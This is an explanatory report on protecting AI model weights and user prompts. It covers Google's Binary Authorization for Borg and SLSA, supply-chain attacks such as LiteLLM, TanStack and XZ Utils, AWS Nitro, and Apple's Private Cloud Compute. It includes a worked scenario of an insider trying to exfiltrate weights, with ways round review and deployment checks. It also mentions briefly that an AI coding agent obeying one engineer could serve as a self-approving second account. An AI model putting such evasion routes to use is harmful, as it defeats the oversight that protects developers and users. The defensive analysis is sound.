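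### Review, provenance and settings

Each service has its own policy. By default, the policy requires that the code come from an approved place in Google's source repository and be compiled by Google's build system, and that the settings go through the same process as the code.

The first requirement relies on review by a second person. Most of Google's source code is in one central repository, and at least one engineer other than the author must approve a change before it goes in. The owners of the affected system must also agree. BAB checks that the code comes from a place that normally accepts only reviewed code, so it doesn't need to assess the review itself.

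People review source code, but servers run the binary files that a build system compiles from it, and a reviewer can't tell by looking whether a binary matches the source. Provenance links the two. It is a signed record of how a program was built, and Google's build system produces one for every build. The record lists the source code and other components used, the build settings, and the hash of the resulting binary, so a binary that someone altered later won't match the record. The build runs in an isolated environment that the engineer who requested it can't access.

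The rule about settings is needed because an approved backup program could leak everything it handles if someone started it with a different destination address. The policy is also a file in the repository, so an engineer who wants to relax it needs a second person's approval.

Services without sensitive data can use a looser policy or turn BAB off, and in rare cases Google grants exceptions to other services. Even the looser policies normally require traceable source code. Google keeps this code for at least 18 months, even if nobody submitted it to the repository, so investigators can read the source of what ran.

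### Watching, blocking and overriding

An operator can run a check like this in audit mode, where a violation only produces a log entry or an alert, or in enforcement mode, where it stops the job. Most organisations would start with audit mode, because enforcing a new rule will block some existing services that are harmless and important. Lees and Chuvakin, whose article also covers a similar product that Google sells, say that Google started this way but found that its operations staff spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. Google now usually enforces the rules on new projects from the outset, after a short trial.

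The choice of mode matters a great deal for model weights because they can be copied quickly. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up one terabyte, which a connection of ten gigabits per second can transfer in about 13 minutes. An alert that someone reads an hour later helps the investigation but doesn't get the weights back.

BAB also compares running jobs with the current policies at least once a day and notifies the owners of any that no longer comply, such as a job that started before the owners tightened the rules. Google doesn't mention shutting these jobs down automatically.

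Developers can override enforcement in an emergency, such as when an outage calls for a repair that nobody has reviewed, or when BAB itself fails and blocks everything. The developer sets an emergency flag and gives a reason, and the job starts. BAB logs the reason with a snapshot of the code, and notifies Google's central security team and the team that owns the service. The daily check also looks for these jobs. Google doesn't say that anyone must review each case afterwards and close it by a deadline. Such a rule would be worth having, since the notifications arrive while staff are busy with the outage.

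Google has published no figures on how often engineers use the override, how many services have exceptions, or how many real attacks BAB has stopped. The case for BAB therefore rests on its sensible design and on Google's statement that it uses BAB widely.

### From BAB to SLSA

In 2021, Google presented Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA, pronounced "salsa"), a public framework based on BAB, which Google had by then used for more than eight years. SLSA gives software producers and buyers a common scale for how well a program is protected against tampering on its way from source code to user, and it lists BAB as a case study. An industry group now develops the framework.

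The scale has changed since. In the early draft, SLSA's *Requirements*, there were four levels that mixed rules for writing code with rules for building it, and only the highest required two-person review. Version 1.0 kept the build rules and dropped the rest. Version 1.2, which SLSA (2025) released in November 2025, brought the others back as a separate Source Track. The working draft of that track, SLSA's *Source requirements*, has two-party review at Level 4. SLSA's *Build* sets out what the build levels require now:

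| Build level | What it requires | What forging the provenance would take |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | There is no provenance to forge |
| 1 | Provenance exists, though perhaps unsigned | Almost no effort |
| 2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the provenance | A deliberate attack, which may be easy |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from them | Exploiting a flaw that is beyond most attackers |

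The build levels don't cover code review, so a supplier can truthfully claim Build Level 3 for a program that only its author has read. A buyer who worries about insiders has to ask for the source level too. Build Level 3 also doesn't cover the outside libraries in the program, each of which has its own level or none.

### An engineer who wants the weights

Suppose an AI company uses a system like BAB, and only its inference service has permission to read the model weights. An engineer on the team that runs this service has written a small program that reads the weights and sends them outside the company.

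She first runs it under her own account, but the storage system denies her access to the weights. She then tries a test identity with a looser policy. The program starts this time, but the test identity doesn't have permission to read the weights either.

Her job does allow her to deploy software under the inference service's identity, so she submits the program there. She compiled it on her laptop, so it has no provenance from the company's build system, and the check rejects it. She then has the build system compile it from her private copy of the source code. The program now has genuine provenance, but the provenance shows that the code did not come from the approved part of the repository, so the check rejects it again. The company also now has a copy of the program.

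Next she keeps the approved inference program but changes one of its settings so that it would save a copy of the weights where she can fetch it. Nobody has approved the new setting, so the job doesn't start.

An employee trying to steal the weights could use the emergency flag to run her program. The security team would receive a notification with her stated reason and a copy of the code, quite possibly after the weights had been stolen. The notification would strongly deter an employee who wants to keep her job and stay out of prison, but it would do little to stop one who is about to leave the country, or an outsider who has stolen an employee's login. The company could disable the flag for any identity that can read the weights, but repairs to the service using that identity would then be slower.

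She could also submit the program for review. A colleague who notices that the code sends the weights to a stranger will reject it, so she would do better to hide that function in a long, tedious change, perhaps as part of a tool for diagnosing crashes. Her success then depends on how carefully one colleague reads the change.

The check does not stop someone who can log in to the server from reading the weights from an approved program's memory, so other controls have to prevent that.

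### Colluding reviewers, and one attacker with two accounts

If the reviewer is an accomplice, the malicious program passes review, is built and signed, and BAB will let it run. SLSA's *Source integrity threats* treats such collusion as outside the framework's scope. The two-person rule still makes theft harder, because an insider must find an accomplice among the few people who can approve that code, and anyone she asks may report her.

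An attacker who controls two accounts can approve their own change without an accomplice. SLSA warns in particular about robot accounts, which programs use to submit changes. An engineer who controls one can have it propose a change and then approve the change from her own account. The same problem arises with an AI coding agent that follows one engineer's instructions. SLSA suggests barring robot accounts from contributing or reviewing code, or requiring more human reviewers when they do.

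An attack on LiteLLM in October 2026 succeeded in roughly this way. LiteLLM is an open-source tool that many AI developers use to connect their programs to models from different companies. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a key that the company behind LiteLLM accidentally published in May. Staff noticed and removed the file but never revoked the key, which gave access to an internal platform where AI agents proposed code changes. That platform held an access token belonging to the owner of all the company's code repositories, and the attacker used it to obtain the tokens of two more engineers.

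LiteLLM releases normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the company's office. That week the company had relaxed the rule to publish more often, and any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen identity to start a release and another to approve it.

The attacker had also tried to get a change to the release process through review, but failed because very few people could approve it. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch that restriction off. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the attacker could have removed the two-person rule in the same way, so the special account might not have protected the release. Approval rules therefore depend on the security of the accounts that can change them.

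A malicious version of LiteLLM, which collected passwords and access keys, was available for about two hours, and the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

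This was LiteLLM's second compromise of the year. After the first, in March, the company rebuilt its release system with isolated environments and short-lived credentials, according to LiteLLM's *v1.83.0*. These are good measures against tampering during a build, but the October attacker did not need to tamper with one, because the release system followed instructions from two people who appeared to be authorised.

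### Compromised build systems and stolen keys

Code review offers little protection if the build system adds malicious code afterwards. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders installed a program on the company's build platform that inserted malicious code during each build. The source code remained clean, and customers received the altered software as an ordinary signed update.

Lees and Chuvakin point out that a policy can require several signatures, for example from the build system, a vulnerability scanner and a team of testers, so that a compromised scanner can't approve a release alone. This helps less if the build system is compromised, because the scanner and the testers then have to recognise malicious code that is already in the program they examine.

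A more recent case shows that malicious software can have accurate provenance. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious packages under the name of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that a change proposed by an outsider ran with the trusted project's privileges and left altered files in a cache that the release build also used. When the release build loaded these files, the attackers' code read a temporary token from the build machine's memory and used it to sign and publish the packages. Their provenance accurately recorded that they came from the right repository, build service and release procedure.

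The attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the French AI company Mistral. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) notes a malicious version of Mistral's Python package as well.

Some reports said that the TanStack packages had met Build Level 3. SLSA disputes this because the build service reached only Level 2, which doesn't require isolation between builds. At Level 3, one build can't plant files in another's cache or reach the signing credentials, so this attack would have failed. That defence of the standard is fair, but the confusion also shows how easily users mistake a valid signature for a high level. Google says its build system prevents builds from influencing each other. SLSA adds that both builds that published malicious packages had ended with an error, so an alarm for packages published by failed builds could have revealed the attack within minutes.

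A Level 3 build system still has administrators. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* gives the example of an on-call engineer who can log in to build machines to fix faults and uses this access to change a build in progress. The suggested defences are approval by a second administrator and a log of what administrators do. If the build is reproducible, an independent party can also rebuild the program from the same source and compare the results.

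An attacker who steals a provenance key can skip the build system and write a record for any program, stating that it came from reviewed source code. A check like BAB will accept the record until someone revokes the key. Leaked firmware keys cause the same problem lower down in the server. The usual defence is to keep the key in a separate system that signs records but never releases the key.

Another approach is to have no long-lived signing key. In November 2026 LiteLLM replaced its stored key with short-lived credentials that its release system obtains for each release. This leaves no stored key to steal, but it would not have stopped the October attack, in which the release system itself signed the malicious version.

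### XZ Utils and the trusted maintainer

The two-person rule works best for code that a company writes itself. Most programs also contain open-source libraries written by outside developers. Google checks that an imported change is appropriate, for example that it is the latest version, but says it often lacks the same review controls for each change those developers make.

The XZ Utils backdoor of 2024 is an example of this risk. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems, and for years a single volunteer did most of the work on it. A contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending useful changes in 2021 and earned enough trust to become a co-maintainer with the right to publish releases. In February and March 2024, this person published two versions containing a hidden backdoor. On some Linux systems, it let anyone with a particular secret key run commands through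 the remote-login service without a password.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor in late March because remote logins on his test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. The backdoored versions had reached test and fast-moving editions of several Linux distributions, but not the stable editions that most servers run. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

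Jia Tan was a maintainer authorised to publish the software and had not stolen an account or a key, and the "latest version" check would have led to the malicious release. Provenance might have helped a little. Part of the backdoor was in the project's public repository, disguised as test data, but the script that activated it was only in the release files. A company that built XZ Utils from the repository would have left that script out, and comparing the repository with the release files would have revealed the difference. An attacker with the same access could have put the script in the repository too, and then only a person reading the code closely would have had a chance of finding it.

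### Approved interpreters and unreviewed experiments

An interpreter is a program that reads instructions from a text file, called a script, and carries them out. Much AI software consists of scripts for the Python interpreter. A policy that approves only the interpreter in effect approves every script that anyone runs with it.

BAB covers part of this problem, because a container's provenance covers the scripts packed inside it, and the settings that determine which script the interpreter runs need approval. A gap remains if an approved program fetches scripts from shared storage while running, or accepts commands typed by a user. Data files can create the same gap. For example, files in Python's pickle format, which AI developers have often used to distribute model weights, can contain instructions that run when a program opens them.

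Martin reports Microsoft's finding that the LiteLLM malware ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even for programs that never used LiteLLM. A check of only the interpreter and the main script would have found both unchanged. A policy has to cover every file the interpreter loads to catch the malware.

BAB's review requirement is hard to apply to AI research, because researchers may change a training script many times a day and can't wait for a colleague to approve each version. Google acknowledges that iterative machine-learning development is poorly suited to review before deployment, and says it has "alternative controls" for such cases but doesn't name them. This is perhaps the most important exception in BAB for the security of model weights, because the researchers who run these experiments often need direct access to the weights.

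## Amazon's Nitro System and servers that operators cannot log in to

Binary Authorization for Borg controls which programs run on Google's servers, but someone who can log in to a server may still read an approved program's memory. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, tries to prevent this by building servers that its own staff cannot log in to. Customers rent these servers through EC2, either whole or as virtual machines, and AWS calls each rented machine an instance. The servers are built on the Nitro System, a combination of hardware and software that AWS launched in 2017.

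### Cards, a security chip and a small hypervisor

On a conventional virtualised server, the main processor runs the customers' virtual machines alongside the provider's software for storage, networking and administration. AWS has moved most of the provider's software onto Nitro Cards, small computers that plug into the motherboard and have their own processors and firmware. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, a customer's data passes directly between the instance and these cards, which encrypt it before it goes to a disk. The encryption keys exist in readable form only in the cards' memory, where neither AWS staff nor code on the main processor can access them.

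One card, the Nitro Controller, manages the rest of the server and is its root of trust. It stores the firmware for the whole machine on an encrypted drive and is the only link between the server and the services that AWS uses to manage EC2.

The Controller manages the Nitro Security Chip, which sits on the motherboard. Much like Titan in Google's servers, the chip can hold the main processors and the BMC in reset, and it intercepts attempts to write to the motherboard's firmware chips. Blocking those writes matters most on bare-metal instances, which are whole servers that customers rent without a hypervisor.

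The hypervisor is the main AWS software left on the main processor. It assigns memory, processor cores and devices, including GPUs and other accelerators, to virtual machines. AWS left out everything else it could, including networking software, a general-purpose file system and a shell for typing commands, so an intruder who exploited a flaw in the hypervisor would have few tools to work with.

### Starting from the Controller outwards

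The Controller starts first, while the Security Chip keeps the main processors and the BMC in reset. Read-only code in the Controller's chip measures and verifies the first firmware it loads from flash. Later stages need data that the Controller can decrypt only with keys locked in a TPM. If the firmware has changed, that data stays encrypted, start-up cannot continue, and AWS takes the server out of service.

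Once it is running, the Controller checks the boot firmware, the BMC's firmware and the other firmware on the motherboard, and then signals the Security Chip to release the processors. The Controller provides the main processor with what appears to be a read-only boot drive. On servers that use the hypervisor, this drive contains a fresh copy of the hypervisor, so an intruder on the motherboard has no stored copy to tamper with.

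AWS has applied formal methods (mathematical proof) to the Controller's boot code. This is most valuable for the read-only part, which AWS sets permanently when it makes the chip. AWS also says it has proved that the code for reading network commands has no memory errors, whatever input it receives.

After start-up, the components are designed to answer commands but never initiate contact, according to AWS's *Passive communications design*. The hypervisor waits for commands from the Controller, which waits for commands from EC2's management services. Even logs and performance figures leave the server only when a management service requests them. Any attempt by the hypervisor or the Controller to open a connection therefore indicates a fault or a break-in and raises an alarm. On an ordinary server, an intruder's connection might go unnoticed among thousands of legitimate ones.

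The rule would probably not catch an intruder who took over the hypervisor just to read a neighbouring virtual machine's data. They could copy it into their own virtual machine and send it out over that machine's normal network connection.

### No mechanism for staff to read memory

AWS claims that there is no mechanism for any person or system to log in to a Nitro host, read an instance's memory or access customers' data on encrypted storage. Staff who maintain a server have to use a limited set of administrative commands, which AWS authenticates and logs, and none of these commands returns customer data. As a result, engineers cannot debug a production server in place and have to reproduce rare faults, with the customer's help, on separate test hardware. AWS openly describes this drawback, which makes its claim a little more believable.

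AWS makes the same claim about AI servers, including instances with its own Trainium and Inferentia chips and several families of GPU instances. The claim now explicitly covers data that customers send to an accelerator. AWSInsider (2024) reported that AWS also planned to encrypt data all the way to its Trainium2 chips and NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. This encryption would help against an interposer, which an attacker can use without a login.

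The claim that operators cannot log in covers the people who run the server, not those who administer the software inside an instance. If an AI company rents a GPU instance, its own administrators can read users' prompts unless the company locks them out. Amazon has the same problem with Bedrock, its service for using models from several developers, because Amazon also runs the software inside those instances. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* describes a newer inference engine for Bedrock that applies Nitro's approach to this software, so that the service's operators have no technical means of reading customers' data.

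### NCC Group's review and what it left out

In late 2022 AWS commissioned NCC Group, which later reviewed Google's Private AI Compute, to examine its claims about the Nitro System. The French edition of the report, *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), covers seven claims. Four are that AWS employees cannot log in to a host, use an administrative command to access customer content on a host, read encrypted storage or read encrypted network traffic. Two are that administrative commands always require authentication and authorisation and are always logged. The last is that hosts run only tested, signed software from an authorised deployment service.

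Redford and Kuan concluded that the architecture fully supports all seven claims. Operators' access tokens expire quickly and work only for particular resources, and quotas limit how many machines one operator can affect in a given period. A malicious operator could therefore do about as much damage as a small hardware failure. The design also forbids emergency procedures that bypass the security controls, whereas Google's system has an emergency flag that lets unreviewed code run.

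The consultants worked mainly from AWS's documents and interviews with its senior engineers. They ran no practical tests and did not examine in depth how particular components were implemented. The hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro Cards and physical security were out of scope. Redford and Kuan state that they cannot vouch for the accuracy of what AWS told them or confirm that the real system matches the design. They also give no assurance about later policy changes, whether voluntary or compelled.

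Liguori's *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* presents the review as confirming AWS's claims, which is fair as far as the design goes. The review is good evidence that AWS has not given its staff a command for reading customers' memory, but it provides very little evidence about whether a flaw in the hypervisor would let someone read it anyway. Redford and Kuan also support the claim about signed software partly by arguing that everyone with authority to change the system has an incentive to keep it secure. That incentive would not protect against an employee who had been bribed or threatened.

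### A proof for part of the hypervisor

AWS has since produced much stronger evidence about part of the hypervisor. In December 2025 it announced the Nitro Isolation Engine. InfoQ (2026) reports that the engine became generally available in June 2026 on instances with AWS's Graviton5 processor. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes it as a small component inside the hypervisor that controls all access to virtual machines' memory, processor registers and devices. The rest of the hypervisor must use a short list of commands and cannot access customers' data directly.

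AWS wrote a mathematical proof that the engine works as specified and had a computer check it. The proof is 330,000 lines long, according to *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026). It shows that no unauthorised party can read or change a virtual machine's private data through the verified commands, that each of these commands meets its specification, and that the code has no memory errors or crashes. The proof covers every possible input and sequence of events within its scope, rather than only the cases a tester thought to try.

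The proof so far covers only the commands for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine, though AWS says it will extend the proof to the engine's other major components. The proof also assumes that the compiler and the hardware work correctly, so it would not cover a processor flaw that leaks data from one virtual machine to another. A more basic limit for AI is that AWS has released the engine for Graviton5 instances, which leaves out GPU servers with Intel or AMD host processors.

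AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the proof, so that they could judge whether AWS has proved the right things. They would still depend on AWS's boot process to load that code on a particular server.

### Who can change the firmware, and what the contract promises

AWS can replace the hypervisor and the cards' firmware while customers' machines are running, with almost no interruption. This lets AWS deliver security fixes quickly, but a later update could also undo the protections that a customer relied on when starting the machine.

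According to AWS's *Change management for the Nitro System*, another team member or stakeholder must review and approve each update, and so must an engineer with long experience of EC2. This is stricter than Google's usual rule of one reviewer besides the author. The update must then pass automated checks that engineers cannot skip. Only the automated release system can use the signing key, and it logs every use.

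AWS sends each update out in waves and automatically reverses it if something goes wrong. This process catches faulty updates better than malicious ones, because a back door that copied memory might cause no visible fault.

These rules restrain individual employees, but AWS as a company could still approve and sign an update that reads customers' memory, on its own initiative or because a government ordered it to. AWS addresses this partly by including the controls that prevent operator access in its service terms, so a customer would have a legal claim if AWS broke those terms.

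The customer would first have to discover the breach and has little means of doing so. Under AWS's terms, updated in May 2026, EC2 customers waive any right of physical access to AWS's servers. The terms also exclude Outposts, AWS equipment that runs in a customer's own building, from any commitment that depends on AWS controlling the building. A model developer whose weights run on a client's Outpost would have to rely on the client's guards and locks instead.

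### What customers can verify

Customers can get cryptographic evidence about the software they run on top of Nitro. NitroTPM, which AWS released in May 2022, gives an instance a virtual TPM. Customers could already set up an instance so that their own administrators had no access to it, but they could not prove to anyone else that a running instance was configured this way. In September 2025, AWS introduced instance attestation to solve this problem, with support for instances with AI chips and GPUs from the start (AWS, 2025).

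The customer first builds an attestable machine image, which contains the operating system and programs that the instance will start with. The build also produces reference measurements that cover everything in the image. The running instance can then request a signed document from NitroTPM, and a verifier compares the measurements in that document with the reference measurements. The verifier can be a program that the customer writes and runs elsewhere, or AWS's Key Management Service, which can refuse to decrypt a secret such as model weights if the measurements don't match.

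Suppose a hospital wants to send medical records to an AI company that runs its model on AWS. The hospital can check the signed document against the reference measurements, but it also needs the source code and a reproducible build to learn what the image does. A builder for reproducible images was ready on launch day, according to the forum post *AWS Announces EC2 Instance Attestation; Day one support for NixOS*.

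AWS has offered a different form of attestation since 2020 with Nitro Enclaves. An enclave is a virtual machine that a customer starts from an ordinary instance, using some of that instance's memory and processor cores. It has no internet connection, permanent storage or login, and by default even an administrator with full control of the parent instance cannot see inside it. Enclaves are useful for small, sensitive jobs such as handling keys, but large models also need accelerators, so instance attestation is usually more relevant for AI servers.

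*A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes three registers that enclaves use to report what they have loaded. Register 0 covers the kernel, its start-up options and all the file archives in the enclave's image. Register 1 covers the kernel, the options and only the first archive. Register 2 covers the remaining archives, which hold the customer's application.

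AWS joins these parts before hashing them, without marking where one ends and the next begins. If the first archive contains AB and the second CD, the joined data is ABCD. Moving C into the first archive gives ABC and D, which also join to make ABCD, so register 0 stays the same, although registers 1 and 2 change. Trail of Bits knew of no way to exploit this, but recommends checking all three registers.

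Trail of Bits also compared copies of the prebuilt start-up program and driver that AWS supplies for enclaves. The copies from an EC2 instance, AWS's public code repository and a fresh build all had different hashes. Differences in the build process could explain this, and Trail of Bits did not find tampering. But a customer who wanted to rule out tampering would have had to reverse-engineer the programs or build their own.

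### Whether Amazon can vouch for itself

AWS signs both kinds of evidence. For enclaves, the signature traces back to an AWS root certificate, and Trail of Bits concludes that customers must trust AWS completely because it owns both the signing key and the servers. Trail of Bits contrasts this with Intel's SGX, an older technology for protecting programs, in which Intel controls the signing key and a cloud provider runs the machine. The provider would need Intel's key or a flaw in Intel's technology to forge a report.

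Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, start from the view that confidential computing should protect customers from the cloud provider. They left Nitro Enclaves out of their comparison of cloud services because Amazon both makes the hardware and provides the service. They also excluded NitroTPM, because it runs outside the virtual machine and the customer has to trust the hypervisor to manage it. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, similarly wants providers to offer attestation of the entire trusted computing base. AWS's reference measurements cover the customer's image, which includes neither the hypervisor nor the cards' firmware.

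If AWS installed a modified hypervisor that copied one customer's memory, the customer's image would not change, so NitroTPM could still report the right measurements and the Key Management Service could still release the key. A customer that runs its own verifier controls the comparison and the key, but the evidence still comes from AWS.

AWS's *Confidential computing* argues that customers care most about protection from the cloud operator, and that Nitro provides it by default without any change to their software. It says attestation is mainly for customers who want protection from their own staff or have to work with partners they don't fully trust. AWS says an enclave has the same protection from the cloud operator as an ordinary instance. Wilson, one of AWS's most senior engineers, told a conference in June 2026 that confidential computing "fundamentally requires trust".

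He has a point, since a customer who relies on AMD or Intel cannot inspect those companies' chips either. Removing logins from every server also protects the many customers who will never set up attestation, and a dishonest employee is a more common threat than a conspiracy by the whole company. But the critics are right that a signature from AWS cannot protect customers from AWS itself. With a separate chip maker, an attacker usually has to compromise or coerce two companies instead of one.

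AWS offers some virtual machines that use AMD's protection, but when Eisoldt and colleagues examined them in early 2025, customers still had to trust AWS. Customers could get a report directly from the AMD processor and check the virtual machine's firmware against published source code, but the report did not cover the operating system, and an AWS tool altered the customer's image before launch. The attestable images that AWS released later that year do cover the operating system, but their measurements come through NitroTPM. Eisoldt and colleagues found that Microsoft and Google also kept control of critical parts of their confidential virtual machines.

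Nitro's design is a strong defence against a dishonest administrator or a stolen staff login, though outsiders have tested little of it in public. AI developers may also worry about Amazon as a competitor, because it trains its own models. The service terms forbid AWS from using customers' content to compete with those customers, but a developer with weights on a Trainium server has no independent way to check that AWS complies.

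## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and its public log of software releases

Like AWS, Apple vouches for its own servers. It designs the chips behind Private Cloud Compute (PCC), writes the operating system and runs the service. To let outsiders check on it, Apple records every release of the server software in a public log and programs its phones to refuse any server running software that isn't in the log.

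PCC handles requests that are too demanding for the user's device from Apple Intelligence, the AI features on Apple's devices. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the post that introduced the service in June 2024, promises that a server uses a request only to answer it, and that nobody except the user can read it, including Apple's staff. Apple can't protect these requests with end-to-end encryption, as it does with iMessage, because the model has to process the prompt unencrypted. The promise therefore depends on the server's software and hardware.

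### The path of one request

Suppose someone asks their iPhone to summarise a long email. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and found that this task goes to PCC, while proofreading stays on the device. The phone doesn't tell the user which requests leave it, and it has no setting that allows only local models. The request then goes through these steps:

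1. The phone asks for servers that can run the model. A load balancer, which spreads work across the servers, offers a small selection of them.
2. The phone checks each server's certificate and attestation, and confirms that the attested measurements match a release in the public log.
3. The phone encrypts the prompt, then encrypts the key to the prompt separately for each server that passed.
4. The phone sends the result through a relay that another company runs, along with a token showing that the device may use the service.
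5. A gateway checks the token and passes the request to a server, which decrypts it, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the email.

The load balancer and the gateway never have a key that could decrypt the prompt. Each server's key is controlled by its Secure Enclave, a separate security processor inside Apple's chips, which is designed so that nobody can copy the key out.

### How the log exposes a secret release

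A transparency log is a public list that its operator can add to but can't alter without detection. Each entry in Apple's log contains the measurements of one release. Operators of such logs usually arrange the entries in a Merkle tree. They hash the entries in pairs, hash the results in pairs, and continue until only one value, the root, is left. They then sign the root.

For example, suppose a log holds four releases with the measurements 41, 27, 58 and 36, and uses the toy hash function from the first section, the remainder after division by 97. The first pair gives H(4127) = 53, the second gives H(5836) = 16, and the root is H(5316) = 78. To prove that release 58 is in the log, the operator sends the phone two values, 36 and 53. The phone computes 16, then 78, and compares 78 with the signed root. In a log of a million releases, the proof would need only about 20 values.

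If the operator later replaced release 58 with 59, the root would change to 81, and anyone who had kept the old root could detect the change. The operator can still add releases. If the next four releases hash to 62, the new root is H(7862) = 05, and the operator can show that the new log contains the old one by supplying 62.

Suppose Apple wanted to run a version of the server software that saves prompts. If Apple left it out of the log, phones would not encrypt anything to the servers running it. If Apple added it, the entry would be permanent, and Apple has promised to publish the software behind every entry. Publishing a harmless version instead wouldn't work, because its hash wouldn't match the log entry.

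Apple could try to show selected phones a different log from the one the public sees, but it would then have signed two contradictory roots. Users can look up on their own devices which server software handled their requests, and Apple gives researchers a tool to check the public log for consistency. Someone still has to compare the phone's records with the public log, and the target of such an attack may never think to do so.

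The log also doesn't stop Apple from openly listing a harmful release. Apple publishes each release within 90 days of its entry in the log, or when the relevant software updates become available, if that is sooner. A harmful release could therefore process requests for up to three months before outsiders could examine it. But if a government forced Apple to deploy a compromised build, the log would keep a permanent record that researchers could investigate.

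### What a server may run

A PCC server starts much like an iPhone. At each stage, the hardware and firmware check the next component against a boot manifest, a signed list of what the machine may load. Apple derives the log entry for a release from this manifest, according to the table of contents of its security guide. *Change record* (2026), from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' policies, reproduces part of that table of contents.

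After start-up, the server can run only programs on a list Apple calls a trust cache. Apple signs the list for one particular server, and the Secure Enclave loads it so that nobody can add to it while the server is running. The server also can't generate new machine code as it runs, which removes a common way for intruders to run their own code. The same kind of integrity protection also covers the models.

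Administrators have no remote shell, debugging tools or general-purpose logging. A server can send out only logs and metrics whose format Apple has specified and reviewed in advance. Apple's restrictions cover the whole machine because, unlike AWS with its Nitro hosts, Apple also runs the inference software.

Before a server handles any user data, it enters what Apple calls Restricted Execution Mode, in which only programs with a policy for that mode can run. Someone trying to spy on the server can then no longer use programs that might help set it up.

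A faulty program might write part of a prompt to the server's disk. The Secure Enclave therefore creates a new random encryption key for the data volume at every restart and never stores it, so a restart makes everything written earlier unreadable. Between restarts, users depend on the software to delete their data. Apple limits the damage from mistakes by regularly replacing the areas of memory that handle requests, but as Dittmar and colleagues point out, no cryptographic protocol can force a server to delete data it has read.

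### Routing requests without knowing the user

Apple assumes that an attacker with enough skill and physical access could get data out of a few servers despite these protections. It tries to prevent such an attacker from choosing whose data they get, an approach it calls target diffusion.

The company running the relay can see the phone's internet address but can't decrypt the request, while Apple receives the request without the address. This keeps requests from being linked to addresses as long as the two companies don't combine their information. Google's Private AI Compute and Meta's Private Processing use relays for the same reason.

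Apple still has to check that a request comes from an eligible device. One service checks the device and gives it a long-lived token, and another exchanges this for batches of one-time tokens. Both use blind signatures, which let a service sign a token without seeing it. In the RSA version, the service has a public exponent e, a private exponent d and a modulus n. The phone hides its token m by choosing a random number r and sending m·rᵉ. The service signs this by raising it to the power d:

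(m·rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ·r (mod n)

The phone divides the reply by r to get mᵈ, an ordinary signature on its token. With the toy values n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, a token of 5 and a random number of 2, the phone sends 7 and receives 28. Dividing by 2 gives 14, and anyone can check that 14³ leaves a remainder of 5, the token, when divided by 33. When the phone later presents 5 and 14, the service can't connect them with the 7 and 28, because other tokens with other random numbers could also have produced 7.

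The load balancer therefore has no information about whose request it is routing. If an attacker controls 5 of 10,000 servers, and each phone encrypts its request to 20 servers picked without regard to the user, the attacker's servers could decrypt about 1% of requests. A person who sends 100 requests would have a 63% chance of sending at least one that the attacker could decrypt. But the attacker couldn't pick that person out in advance, and would have to recognise them from the text, which may not be hard if the text is a summary of their email.

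An attacker who also controlled the load balancer could offer phones only compromised servers. Apple says that outsiders can audit the selection statistically, so they would notice if a few servers were chosen far too often.

Dittmar and colleagues tested the tokens on the live service by changing the copies stored on their own devices, and found that it did not always work as Apple describes:

- PCC accepted one-time tokens from a different Mac, although Apple's documentation says that it checks whether they belong to the long-lived token.
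- The same "one-time" token worked for between two and five requests.
- Servers accepted a long-lived token with its signature blanked out, although the published source code checks that signature.

They also noticed that each one-time token contains a hash of the long-lived token and a random value. Anyone who has all three can tell which requests came from the same device. Apple reduces this risk by giving all three only to the server that processes the request.

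None of this allowed the researchers to read anyone's prompts, and a request still needed a valid one-time token. The apparently inactive signature check is the most telling result, because the check was in code that Apple had published for inspection. Someone reading that code would have wrongly concluded that the running service checked signatures.

### What outsiders can inspect and rebuild

In October 2024, Apple published *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* and opened the system to anyone who wants to examine it. Apple publishes the software image of every production release. The images include the bootloader and the Secure Enclave's operating system in unencrypted form, which Apple had not provided for any earlier product.

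Researchers can run a release in a virtual research environment on a Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16 gigabytes of memory. Apple adapts the kernel and the start-up process for this environment, but the programs that run on top of them are the same as on a real server. The environment uses demonstration models instead of the ones that serve users.

Apple also publishes source code for some security-relevant parts, under a licence that restricts its use. These include the code that creates and checks attestations, the phone's PCC client, the program that filters a server's logs, and the research tools. The rest is available only as compiled programs, without the function names that would make them easier to follow.

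Reproducible builds would let outsiders check that a released program was compiled from the published source code. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. An outsider can then compile the source, hash the result and compare the hash with the log. Normal builds often aren't reproducible because the compiler inserts details such as dates and file locations. Dittmar and colleagues report that PCC has no reproducible builds, so outsiders can't confirm that any of Apple's released programs match their source code, even when that code is public. Outsiders can confirm that a published image is the one in the log, but they have to reverse-engineer the compiled code to find out what it does.

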